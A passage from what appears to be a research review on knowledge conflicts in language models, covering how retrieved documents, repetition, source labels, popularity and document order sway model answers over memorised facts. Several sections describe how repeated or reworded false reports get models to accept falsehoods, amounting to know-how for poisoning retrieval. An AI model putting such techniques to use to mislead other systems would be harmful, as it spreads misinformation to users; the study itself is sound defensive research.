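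The further an altered figure was from the answer a model had given without the page, the less often the model accepted it. Models also followed the page less often when they had assigned a higher probability to their original answer. Depending on the topic, a rise of 10 percentage points in that probability went with a fall of 1 to 4.5 percentage points in how often the model followed the page. Both patterns are in the direction that Bayes' rule requires. They also make small errors more dangerous, because a dose that is wrong by 20% looks much more believable than one that is wrong by a factor of ten.

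### How the task changes reliance on memory

Most of this work dates from 2022 to 2024, and nearly all of it tests models on answering questions from documents. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) kept the facts the same and varied the task. They tested GPT-5.2, a commercial model from December 2025, and five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each question they prepared one passage that agreed with the model's memory, one that contradicted it plausibly and one that contradicted it implausibly. For example, if a model's memorised answer was that flying boulders had carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible contradiction attributed the grooves to Mars's gravity and the implausible one attributed them to a dance party.

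Conflict between the passage and the model's memory made little difference when the task was only to copy out the sentence containing the answer. It made a large difference when the researchers told GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge. Plausible contradictions still changed most of its answers, with accuracy falling from 89.2% with an agreeing passage to 33.7%. With implausible contradictions, accuracy was 71.8%.

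GPT-5.2's memory also affected its answers when it was told to use only the passage. It scored about 31 points lower when the passage was implausible than when the passage matched its memory. The researchers fairly count both results as failures to follow instructions, but the second is partly reassuring for someone worried about misinformation, because the lower score came from the model not repeating absurd claims. The researchers also tried weaker and stronger wordings of the instructions on two of the small models, which changed the scores but not the overall pattern.

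Another test compared the effects of explanation and repetition. The models read passages supporting two conflicting answers and were supposed to report both. The researchers either added an explanation to the contrary passage or repeated the passage until it was about as long as the explained version. The explanation had almost no effect on the kind of error the models made. Repeating the passage added no new reasons or sources, yet it raised the share of errors in which a model gave only the contrary answer from 23% to 48%.

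Researchers often use a language model to grade free-text answers in such experiments, and Sun and colleagues also found that the grader's memory can distort its marks. In 50 examples, GPT-4o's grades agreed with human grades less well than two humans agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). In one case the question was whether you can treat a toothache at home. The model under test answered yes, as the answer key required, and repeated the passage's advice to put motor oil on the tooth. GPT-4o marked the answer as incorrect because the advice was harmful.

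### False documents beside correct ones

In *MISLEADQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison between one-sided and two-sided evidence on six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote 959 multiple-choice questions, such as what California's minimum wage was on 1 January 2015. Each question came with a correct statement, a false statement, and a true statement about something slightly different, such as the wage a year later. The last two statements supported the same wrong option.

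On questions that a model could answer correctly without any document, it chose the wrong option in 75.4% of cases after reading only the false statement. Adding a single correct statement prevented most of these errors, reducing the rate to 21.0%. These results correspond to memorisation ratios of about 19% and 79%. Xie and colleagues found a similar jump in other models in 2023, but here the model's memory was always correct.

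A correct statement protects the models better when it comes before the false one. They chose the wrong option in 3.9% of cases when the correct statement came first and in 38.1% when the false one did. In this experiment the statements came after the question, so the first one was also the closest to the question. In *CONFLICTBANK* the documents came before the question, and the larger models favoured the last document, which was again the closest. Closeness to the question could explain both results, but Wang and colleagues note that their layout cannot separate its effect from an advantage of coming first.

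True statements about the wrong year, place or person also misled the models. When no other statement was given, the models chose the wrong option in an average of 29.3% of cases, although one model, OLMo-2-13B, raised that average considerably with a rate of 72.8%. When asked whether such a statement applied to the question, the models correctly answered no only 62.4% of the time. Even on the questions where they answered this correctly, they chose the wrong option in 20.3% of cases. Adding the correct statement reduced these errors to 0.9%.

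The statements were single sentences, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that had it. Larger models, or models that reason before they answer, might do better.

### Whether models mention the conflict

A model that follows a false document does less harm if its answer also tells the user that the document contradicts the model's memory. *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in five recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and a Gemini model. From 150 exam-style questions in psychology, economics and health, the researchers kept the 86 that were suitable and that every model usually answered correctly. For each question, a language model that was not told which answer was right wrote a document supporting a believable wrong answer. In the first experiment, the documents read like encyclopedia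 articles, and each model had to choose an answer and justify it in a few sentences.

The models chose the false document's answer in most cases, and more often on these questions than on two older question sets, one from Xie and colleagues and the other called FaithEval. FaithEval uses claims that openly contradict common knowledge, and it was the only set on which the models mostly answered from memory. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 answered from memory most often, while the Gemini model behaved more like the two open models. Newer models are still susceptible, at least when the false document is plausible and nothing contradicts it.

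Following such a document can be reasonable, but not telling the user about the disagreement is harder to defend. Only about a third of the answers mentioned it, with GPT-5.4 doing so most often. Answers to the psychology questions, on which the documents misled models most, contained the fewest warnings.

The Gemini model and the two open models mentioned the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning, the text that a model produces before its answer, than in the answer itself. Chat services often hide this text, so many users would never see a warning that appears only there. Claude Sonnet 5 instead mentioned the conflict mainly in its answers.

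In every model, responses that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer. A model that is more confident in its memory may do both, so this does not establish that pointing out a conflict helps a model resist the document. Some responses, mostly from the Gemini and Qwen models, pointed out the conflict but still gave the document's answer.

In a second experiment, the researchers put the false documents into realistic requests, such as updating personal notes or drafting an official leaflet. The models could also refuse these requests. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often than the others when the text was meant for official use. GPT-5.4 usually completed the request but corrected the false claim more often than any other model.

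## Popular and obscure subjects: how training frequency strengthens a memory

How firmly a model keeps a remembered answer depends partly on how much its training text covered the subject. To establish this, researchers first had to find out which facts models remember, and then test how well models stick to those facts when given documents that contradict them.

### What models recall without documents

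Most standard question sets ask about well-known subjects. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA to cover obscure ones as well. Many of the questions in the experiments described so far come from PopQA. The researchers drew facts at random from Wikidata, a public database, and turned them into about 14,000 questions using templates for 16 kinds of fact, such as a film's director or a person's birthplace. Each question has a popularity score based on the subject's Wikipedia page views.

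Ten models answered the questions without documents. GPT-3, the strongest, got 35% right. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects it got 19% right, not much better than two GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters (15% and 16%). Larger models did better overall mainly because they had memorised more about popular subjects. Some of the correct answers about obscure subjects were probably guesses, since a name often indicates a person's nationality. Accuracy was high on questions about which country something is in, and was only weakly related to popularity.

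Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents in public training collections that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM-176B, a 2022 model with public training data, answered 25% of quiz questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The counts are rough, because when the researchers checked 300 of the documents by hand, only a third contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27% contained something relevant.

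There is some evidence that the correlation doesn't arise simply because questions about rare facts are harder. Kandpal and colleagues found that people who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest training documents, though these people could read the answers and didn't have to remember them.

For a better test, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, and trained a second model on what was left. The second model was much less accurate than the first on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, and both did badly on questions that had few. The deletions removed about 30% of the training text and made the second model slightly worse in general, so the missing facts may not account for the whole drop. But Chang and colleagues found the same dependence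 on frequency when they added passages instead of removing them. The two experiments are strong evidence that repeating a fact in the training text makes a model more likely to recall it.

The percentages are out of date. GPT-4 answered 51% of PopQA correctly when Xie and colleagues tested it in 2023, compared with GPT-3's 35%. But Smith and colleagues still found a gap between well-known and obscure subjects in DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need roughly a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts, but they extrapolated from 2022 models and assumed that only model size would change.

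Asking a second model may not help much, because models from different developers probably have many of the same gaps. Kandpal and colleagues compared five training collections that different groups had built in different ways. Questions with more relevant documents in one collection tended to have more in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

### Popular subjects in knowledge conflicts

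Models also hold on to their answers more often when the subject is popular. When Xie and colleagues gave four models from 2023 one document on each side, the memorisation ratio rose with the subject's page views. GPT-4 kept its memory in about 80% of cases on the most popular questions, compared with 65% over the whole set. (Popularity here is that of the subject, not of the source making the claim.)

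Jin and colleagues found the same tendency on PopQA subjects with popularity scores from about 100 to a million. For obscure subjects, models mostly gave the answer in the documents. As popularity rose, they gave the memorised answer more often.

The difference between popular and obscure subjects suggests that stronger memories have more influence on the answer. A ratio of 80% alone is not a sign of bias, because the documents were evenly split.

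In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, GPT-4 may have kept its memory more often on popular subjects partly because the documents contradicting it were more often false. Those documents were false mainly when the model's memory was right, which is more often the case on popular subjects. Xie and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that the models had seen popular facts more often in training, but they did not measure this.

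### A measure of susceptibility

The memorisation ratio is usually a single figure for a whole set of questions. In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues defined a score for each subject, which they call susceptibility. It measures how much a model's answer to a question about that subject depends on the text placed before the question:

susceptibility = H(answer) − H(answer | context)

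H is entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many answers and zero when it puts all its probability on one. The first term is the entropy of the model's answers pooled over all the contexts. The second is the entropy within each context, averaged over the contexts. If the context makes no difference, the two terms are equal and the score is 0.

Suppose a researcher uses two contexts equally often, one naming Oslo as a country's capital and the other naming Lima. If the country is invented, a model might always repeat the context. Its answer is then certain within each context, but its pooled answers are split evenly between Oslo and Lima, so the score is ln 2, or 0.69. If the country is Hungary, the model might answer "Budapest" 80% of the time and repeat the context 20% of the time. Its pooled answers are then 80% Budapest, 10% Oslo and 10% Lima, with an entropy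 of 0.64. Subtracting the entropy within each context, 0.50, gives a score of only 0.14.

This score can register a shift in probability even when the model's most likely answer stays the same. But it counts every kind of influence, including contexts that make the model more confident in the true answer, so high susceptibility doesn't necessarily mean that a model is easily misled.

Du and colleagues measured susceptibility in the Pythia models, whose training data is public, on 122 kinds of question. For each kind they used 50 real subjects, 50 invented ones and 600 short contexts. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, answers about real subjects were significantly less susceptible than answers about invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds with open questions and 61 with yes-or-no questions. The difference generally grew with model size, and the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, showed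 no significant difference.

Comparing real subjects with invented ones is coarse, so they also counted how often each subject appeared within 50 words of its answer in the training text. This count correlated only weakly with susceptibility (−0.23), though in the expected direction. Subjects that were rare in the training text had susceptibility scores ranging from low to high, while very common subjects seldom had high scores. Frequent mention seems to limit susceptibility, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

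### Attention heads that recall and attention heads that copy

Other researchers have looked inside the network for the parts that determine which answer the model gives. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, processes text in layers, each containing several attention heads. An attention head weights each earlier word and carries information from those words to the position where the model predicts the next word. The heads add their outputs to a running total, so researchers can estimate how much each head raises or lowers the score of a particular word.

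Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used this method on capital cities. They told a model, for example, that the capital of Poland is London and then asked it for Poland's capital. Pairing every country with every wrong capital gave almost 63,000 such prompts. Instead of using page views, they counted how often each country and city appeared in the 210 million documents that the Pythia models had trained on.

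The more often a country appeared in the training text, the more often the models gave its real capital instead of the false one in the prompt. They were also less likely to accept a false capital with a common name, such as Beijing, than one with a rare name, such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. One possible reason is that placing Beijing in Poland contradicts strong memories about both Poland and China. Larger models gave the real capital more often, and as model size increased, this improvement appeared first for the most frequently mentioned countries and then for rarer ones.

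Among the 384 attention heads in Pythia-1.4B, Yu and colleagues identified one that strongly promoted the remembered capital and another that promoted the city in the context. Without any intervention, the model gave the context's city 26% of the time and the real capital 43% of the time. When they multiplied the memory head's output values by −0.7, which reverses its effect, the model gave the context's city 86% of the time and the real capital 4% of the time. Results also became similar for countries mentioned often and rarely in training, so the influence of training frequency on this task depends heavily on this one head.

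Strengthening the head that promoted the context's city was less effective. It raised the share of answers giving that city by 12 percentage points and left the frequency effect in place. Someone worried about misinformation would want to strengthen the memory head instead, but this worked even less well, raising the share of real capitals only from 43% to about 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that attention may be the wrong place to intervene, because earlier work had traced stored facts to a different part of each layer.

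The result also did not extend to a broader set of facts about companies, people and other subjects, where the same adjustments made both kinds of answer less common and invalid answers more common. The words the memory head promoted most were largely geographical, so it seems to deal with places rather than remembered facts in general.

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used a wider range of facts. A typical prompt begins with "Redefine", states that Google developed the iPhone, and then repeats the sentence up to the company's name, leaving the model to supply the name. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, gave the true answer 4% of the time, and Pythia-6.9B gave it 30% of the time.

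The heads that favoured the truth mostly attended to the word "Google" and lowered its score, rather than raising the score of "Apple" as Ortu and colleagues had expected. The researchers then multiplied these heads' attention to the false word by five. This changed two attention values in GPT-2 and three in Pythia, out of tens or hundreds of thousands, and both models then gave the true answer about half the time. Unlike the work on capitals, this experiment does not show how popularity shifts the balance, because it did not measure training frequency.

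### How later work revised the picture

These heads apparently suppress copying of any kind, whether the copied claim is true or false. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested whether the heads suppress only falsehoods by putting the true answer into the first sentence, so that copying it was correct. If they did, strengthening them should have made no difference. But when the researchers strengthened them by a factor of ten, the share of true answers fell below 70% in both models.

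In 62% of the prompts used for GPT-2, the subject's name contained the correct answer, as "Microsoft Office 2007" does when the question is who made it. With the heads strengthened by a factor of ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts and 23% of the rest. Much of the apparent recall was therefore copying from a different part of the prompt. The difference was smaller in Pythia, which probably did recall more facts.

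Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiment and extended it to Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024. They found one head that strongly promoted the false answer, while the heads that favoured the true answer were more spread out. Switching off the first head, or strengthening the two most influential heads that favoured the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Newer models may spread this function across more heads, or the method may miss the important heads.

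Rewording the prompt is much simpler than changing the attention heads, and it also made GPT-2 give more true answers. When the second half of the prompt was a question ("What company developed iPhone?") instead of an unfinished copy of the false sentence, 50% of answers were true, compared with 5% for the original wording. The two sets of prompts were not identical, but the effect was about as large as that of changing the attention heads. This suggests that small models often repeat a false claim because they are continuing a pattern in the text, not because they have compared the claim with memory. The wording before the claim had a smaller effect, with slightly fewer true answers when the false sentence followed "Fact Check" than when it followed "Redefine".

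Both replications found that the important heads vary with the subject area. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding of a geographical head, and makes it unlikely that any individual head is a general switch between memory and context. All of these models had been trained only to predict text, not to act as chat assistants, so Dotsinski and colleagues warn against extending the results to assistants.

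### Hard to correct and easy to falsify

A strong memory makes a model less likely to accept a false document, but also less likely to accept a correction. The second effect matters most for well-known facts that have changed, such as who holds the World Cup, and for widespread misconceptions.

The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Yu and colleagues tested true facts about capitals, and most PopQA facts, such as birthplaces and film directors, never change. A single fluent document was usually enough to change a model's answer when no other document contradicted it. A model should therefore be hardest to correct when a search also returns pages that repeat the old claim. Popular misconceptions and recently outdated facts are likely to have many such pages.

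When a subject is obscure, the model's memory of it is weak or missing, so the document largely determines the answer. This is very useful when the document is good. Mallen and colleagues found that on the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters and a single retrieved Wikipedia passage did better than GPT-3 without one. But a model that relies on the passage it is given will also rely on a false one, and the live web may have few other pages that contradict it.

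Unhelpful passages caused some errors even when they weren't written to mislead. For 10% of all PopQA questions, retrieval caused GPT-3 to give a wrong answer when it could otherwise have answered correctly. Only 14% of the passages retrieved for those questions contained the right answer, compared with 42% across the whole set.

Telling a model to trust its memory more would make it less accurate on obscure subjects, where its memory is unreliable. To improve on those subjects, it would have to get better at judging the documents.

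Mallen and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the system searches only when a subject's popularity is below a threshold. The best version, using GPT-3, answered 46.5% of PopQA correctly, 5.3 percentage points more than the best system that treated all questions alike. Such a system is less exposed to false pages about famous people, but it also misses changes to well-known facts. PopQA hardly measures this weakness because few of its answers go out of date.

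### What page views leave unproved

Page views measure how many people look up a subject, not how many training documents state a particular fact about it. Mallen and colleagues used page views because counting mentions in a huge collection takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results, and because developers of models such as GPT-3 keep their training data private. The researchers acknowledge that page views change over time and may not match how often people discuss a subject on the web.

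Page views can be a poor guide to how often a model has seen a particular fact. A film star's article may get a million views a month while hardly any page names the star's father. PopQA would class a question about the father as popular, although a model may have seen the answer only once or twice. Kandpal and colleagues found evidence of this problem when they counted documents that mentioned only the subject of a question. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, that count no longer correlated with accuracy.

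The results of Xie and colleagues and Jin and colleagues are therefore about popularity, and training frequency is only a plausible explanation for them. The work on capitals and the work on susceptibility scores provide more direct evidence about training frequency because both used counts from the training text, but their results are still correlations. Countries that appear often in training text are also larger and richer, and their capitals appear in more kinds of document.

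Kandpal and colleagues did change the training text, but they tested only recall. None of these studies changed how often a fact appeared in training and then checked whether the model still gave that fact when a document contradicted it. That experiment would separate the effect of frequency from the effects of everything else that makes a subject popular, and a small model would be enough for a first attempt.

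## Experiments that vary the number of documents behind a claim

A search seldom returns exactly one document for each side of a dispute. A hoax may fill most of the top results, or a single correction may appear among many copies of an old error. Researchers have therefore varied how many documents support each answer, first to test whether models follow the majority, and later to test whether they respond to the number of sources or just to the amount of text.

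### Outnumbering the model's memory

Xie and colleagues extended their two-document experiment to sets of three and four. They added Wikipedia passages that supported the true answer and had ChatGPT write more documents to balance the sides. The table gives memorisation ratios on PopQA for six of their eight models, all from 2023.

| Model | Memory has 1 of 3 documents | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
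|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 30.0% | 43.0% | 63.3% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4 | 50.3% | 65.4% | 75.4% | 91.0% |
| PaLM2 | 15.8% | 56.8% | 53.9% | 69.9% |
| Llama2-7B | 34.6% | 58.4% | 65.1% | 83.7% |
| Llama2-70B | 21.6% | 58.4% | 62.9% | 72.9% |
| Vicuna-33B | 49.5% | 51.7% | 75.7% | 87.7% |

All eight models gave their remembered answer more often when two of the three documents supported it than when only one did. For ChatGPT, the rate nearly tripled. When two of the three documents contradicted the remembered answer, GPT-4 and Vicuna-33B kept it most often, about half the time.

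An extra document often had more effect when it agreed with the model's memory. When ChatGPT had one document on each side, adding a second supporting document raised its ratio by 43 points, while adding a second contrary document lowered it by 13. GPT-4, Qwen-7B and both Vicuna models showed the same asymmetry. The two changes were about equal in Llama2-7B, and the contrary document had more effect in PaLM2 and Llama2-70B. The asymmetry is better evidence of confirmation bias than a high ratio on an even split, which Bayes' rule can justify. It is not conclusive, because the added documents may not have been equally persuasive.

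The same doubt applies to another finding by Xie and colleagues. Increasing the number of documents on each side from one to two raised the ratio on PopQA for every model except PaLM2. Equally reliable additions to both sides should cancel out, so they interpreted the rise as a stronger confirmation bias. But on their yes-or-no questions, the ratio hardly changed for ChatGPT (50.0% and 48.9%) or GPT-4 (72.8% and 72.9%).

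The majority effect was also weaker on the yes-or-no questions. When one document supported the answer a model remembered and two contradicted it, five of the eight models still gave the remembered answer more than half the time, and Vicuna-7B did so 86.1% of the time.

Jin and colleagues gave Llama2-7B sets of 5, 10 or 20 documents and varied the ratio of true to misleading ones. The model tended to give the answer that more of the documents supported, and adding documents did not reliably make it more accurate. They also tested all eight of their models with equal numbers of true and misleading documents. ChatGPT's answers contained 61% of the words in the correct answer, down from 72% without the misleading documents. For FLAN-UL2, a smaller model, the figure fell from 71% to 42%.

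The effect also appears in newer models and with documents that researchers did not write for the purpose. *Joint Constraint Aggregation for Qualifier-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented QA* (2026) describes a test of Qwen3-30B with passages from each question's top 20 search results. Some passages supported the right answer and others supported a near-miss, a wrong answer close to the right one. On most of the question sets, the researchers changed the mix from four passages for the right answer and one for the near-miss to one for the right answer and four for the near-miss. This made the model choose the near-miss more often in all 15 combinations of question set and answering method they tried, by a factor of 1.4 to 9.7.

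A model can also leave out a true answer when another answer has more support. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a set of questions that can have several right answers. For example, a model asked when Michael Jordan was born should give one year for the basketball player and another for a professor of the same name. In one test, Llama 3.3 70B received only true documents, with one document supporting one answer and one, two or three supporting the other. The model got credit only for giving both answers, and its score fell by up to 8% as the imbalance grew. The drop is small, but the model had no reason to leave out either answer.

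Adding false documents lowered the score much more. The researchers started with one document for each of two right answers, and the score fell by 46% when they added as many as three documents supporting a wrong answer. This figure overstates how far the model followed the majority, because an answer that mentioned the false claim got no credit even if it also gave both true answers.

Following the majority is reasonable when the documents are independent. None of these experiments varied whether the documents depended on each other, so they cannot show whether models respond to the number of independent sources or to the amount of text.

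### Two accounts, or one account twice

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They tested 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on facts about invented people, places and organisations, so the models could not have memorised the answers. For each question, two tables gave different values for the same fact, such as where an organisation has its headquarters.

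The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each value when neither table had a source, then added sources and measured again. For example, one table might be attributed to a government agency and the other to a social media user. If the probability of the agency's value then rises from 50% to 60%, the model's preference for the agency is 10 percentage points. The researchers showed every pair of tables in both orders so that any bias toward the first table would cancel out.

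All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked as having no source available. Eleven preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, and government agencies ranked highest overall. This order generally seems sensible, although a government agency can be wrong and a private individual can be an expert.

The models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. A large audience is weak evidence that a source is right about a particular fact, so this preference would make models more likely to accept falsehoods posted by popular accounts. Ashkinaze and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no relation between the popularity of real news sites and how far models revised their answers. The results may differ because Schuster and colleagues stated audience size explicitly and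 set two sources directly against each other.

Repetition outweighed the model's preference for government sources. The researchers set one government table against social media sources in three ways, and compared the model's preference with its preference when each side had one table and one source.

| Social media side | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, from two accounts | 33.9 points |
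| The same table twice, from one account | 30.0 points |
| One table naming both accounts | 6.2 points |

All 13 models preferred the social media value when the table appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same account. They still preferred the government's value when two accounts shared a single table.

Two accounts that agree provide the same evidence whether their names appear above one table or above two identical tables. Printing the table a second time changed the preference by about 28 points, while adding a second account changed it by only 4 to 6. The apparent majority effect in this experiment is therefore mostly an effect of repetition.

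Sources still made some difference. Repeating a table had an even larger effect when neither side had a source, so the government label must have offset part of the effect of repetition. Schuster and colleagues later retrained one of the smaller models to make repetition less influential.

Sun and colleagues had also found that repeating a passage made models more likely to report only that passage's answer. But both experiments repeated text word for word, and Schuster and colleagues also required models to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Online copies of a story often differ in wording, and a model that writes out its reasoning might identify their common origin.

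*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested the effect of reworded copies. Four models first answered controversial questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, without documents. Each model then read up to ten paragraphs that opposed its answer. These were either different paragraphs from web pages that Google returned or GPT-4o's rewordings of a single such paragraph.

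| Model | Changed answer, different paragraphs | Changed answer, rewordings of one |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Rewordings changed more answers than different paragraphs did in every model, but it took more of them to change an answer. Models that changed their answer did so after an average of 1.7 to 2.2 rewordings, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 different paragraphs. In Llama-3.1-70B, different paragraphs had more effect when there were only one or two, but rewordings had more effect as the number increased.

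Naphade concludes that the models mistake repetition for consensus. However, GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, while the other paragraphs came straight from web pages. Tan and colleagues found that models strongly prefer machine-written passages to retrieved ones, so this preference could also explain the result. Having GPT-4o reword the other paragraphs too would remove this problem.

Rewordings had less of an advantage over different paragraphs when the model had already read one paragraph on each side. Models then changed their answers less often, and in Llama-3.1-70B different paragraphs kept more of their influence than rewordings did. In the smaller models, rewordings were still sometimes more effective. Even one dissenting page in the search results may therefore offer some protection against a heavily repeated claim.

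Naphade also found that Llama-3.1-70B agreed with the majority of the documents on 69% of questions when it read all of them. This is weak evidence of a majority effect, because the documents hardly changed the model's average probability for "yes" (68.1% before reading and 68.8% after). Much of the agreement may have existed beforehand, since the model had probably learned from similar web pages.

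Asking the model which document influenced its answer does not help much either. For 200 questions, Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its answer most if removed, then removed each document in turn to check. The model was right 26% of the time.

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. Griffin and colleagues reported a similar effect in 2023 in a language model that is no longer available. The model rated repeated statements higher for truth but not for interest or importance, so repetition didn't simply raise all its ratings. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) extended the design to several models in simulated social media settings and found that the effect varies by model.

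### Reprints of a single news report

Metales and colleagues asked models to judge one claim at a time as "True" or "False", without a rival claim. A developer might use models this way to decide which news another model should learn from. The reports came from invented outlets, and copies differed only in the outlet's name. The table below gives the share of 80 false claims about invented people that each model accepted.

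| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten copies, ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three reports in different words | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

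Without any report, the models accepted almost none of these claims. When given reports, they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, because the reports were their only evidence. The rate at which they accepted false claims therefore measures how much weight they gave the reports, not how well they could distinguish true claims from false ones.

The two small models accepted more false claims when the same report was repeated, although the copies added no new evidence. Three copies instead of one raised the share of accepted falsehoods from 21% to 90% for phi4 and from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2. When phi4 was given an "Unsure" option, the share of claims it answered "True" to still rose from 33% after one report to 96% after three copies.

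Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the claims after a single report from an outlet it had never encountered, so copies could add little. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76% with copies, but the rise was not statistically significant. It accepted every claim when the three reports had different wording, which suggests that repetition affected it much more when the wording varied. A hoaxer could produce such reports by having a language model reword the story.

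Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims when the copies came with a note that they were reprints of a single wire story. This was an overcorrection, because three copies should count as much as one report, and the model had accepted 64% of the claims after one report. With the note, it also accepted none of the true claims about invented people. When the researchers attached a similar note to the three differently worded reports, acceptance fell from 100% to 36%. The model seems to have treated the note as a warning about the claim.

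The note had less effect on the other models, and no significant effect on phi4 or Llama 3.2. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Flash still accepted 79% of the claims when there were three copies, but only 20% when there were ten. A false note saying that the copies were independent did not significantly raise acceptance in any model.

Both small models accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. The longer input might explain this, so the researchers also placed the three copies among seven reports on other subjects. phi4 still accepted 93% of the claims, which rules out length as the main cause for that model, but Llama 3.2's acceptance rate fell to 40%. Some of phi4's drop came from answers that were cut off before giving a verdict. Without those answers, it accepted 61% after ten copies, still well below 90%. The models may have treated ten identical reports as a sign of unreliability,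 but the experiment cannot establish this.

The results for copies from a single outlet partly conflict with those of Schuster and colleagues, who found that repetition from one account was nearly as effective as repetition from two. Here, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet, but 71% when they came from three. phi4 was in between, at 62%, so it responded to both repeated text and the number of outlets.

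Different tasks are a more likely reason for the conflict than model size, because both studies tested the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. A model given two rival tables has to favour one, and repetition can decide which, whereas a model given a single claim can reject it. Three identical articles from one newspaper may then look more like an error than confirmation. Repetition from a single source may therefore matter most when a model has to choose between competing answers.

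Attributing the three identical reports to well-known news organisations (Reuters, the Associated Press and the BBC) lowered acceptance from 90% to 55% for phi4 and from 76% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some extra doubt is reasonable, since it would be odd for three rival organisations to publish exactly the same text.

The models' memorised knowledge limited the effect of copies but did not remove it. When falsehoods contradicted facts the models knew, three copies raised phi4's acceptance from 7% to 24% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 6% to 16%. Three copies raised phi4's acceptance of legitimate updates by a similar amount, from 5% to 20%.

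Near-copies are common in real news. Metales and colleagues linked 18.9% of the articles they sampled to a near-copy elsewhere. These articles formed 12,243 groups. Most groups covered only two outlets, but 4,693 covered three or more, and 165 covered between 11 and 50. In this experiment, three copies were enough for both small models to favour the repeated claim. Metales and colleagues also checked 150 of the linked pairs and found that 27 matched only because of shared standard text, such as login pages. Ignoring such text removed most of the false matches and hardly changed the estimate.

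The articles predate cheap rewording by language models, so the present share of near-copies could be different.

### Following what other agents choose

A model can also learn of agreement from a record of what others have chosen. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes experiments in which language model agents and people chose from a list of songs. Some chose independently, while others saw how many recommendations each song had received. The agents were prone to herding, in which early choices attract later ones.

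In the version with the strongest influence, the researchers also sorted the songs by popularity, so a habit of choosing from the top of the list would look like herding. When agents chose independently, most models showed little of this habit, and less than people did. The habit probably explains only a small part of the agents' herding, unless the recommendation counts made agents pay more attention to the top of the list.

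Song choices have no right answer, so following other people's recommendations is not an error, unlike accepting a false claim. The experiment is still relevant to misinformation because another model that reads the agents' conclusions may treat the agents as independent sources even when they copied one another.

Shapira and colleagues told models about sources that agreed on a false claim. On factual questions, these sources influenced the models even when the researchers used the claim to challenge an answer the model had already given. The models' only evidence that the sources were independent was a statement in the prompt.

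### What breaks a tie

When both sides have equal support, the order of the documents often influences the answer. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* tested seven models on summarising several equally valid documents. It estimated each document's contribution by measuring how much including it raised the probability of the finished summary.

The first document contributed the most in all seven models, which included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The imbalance was greatest in Llama-3.1-8B when the documents described different people or things with the same name, where the first document contributed 69.0% even though the sets averaged about three documents. When the documents gave different perspectives on an issue, the first contributed 35.0%, compared with about 22% if all had contributed equally. Shuffling the documents did not remove the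 advantage of whichever came first.

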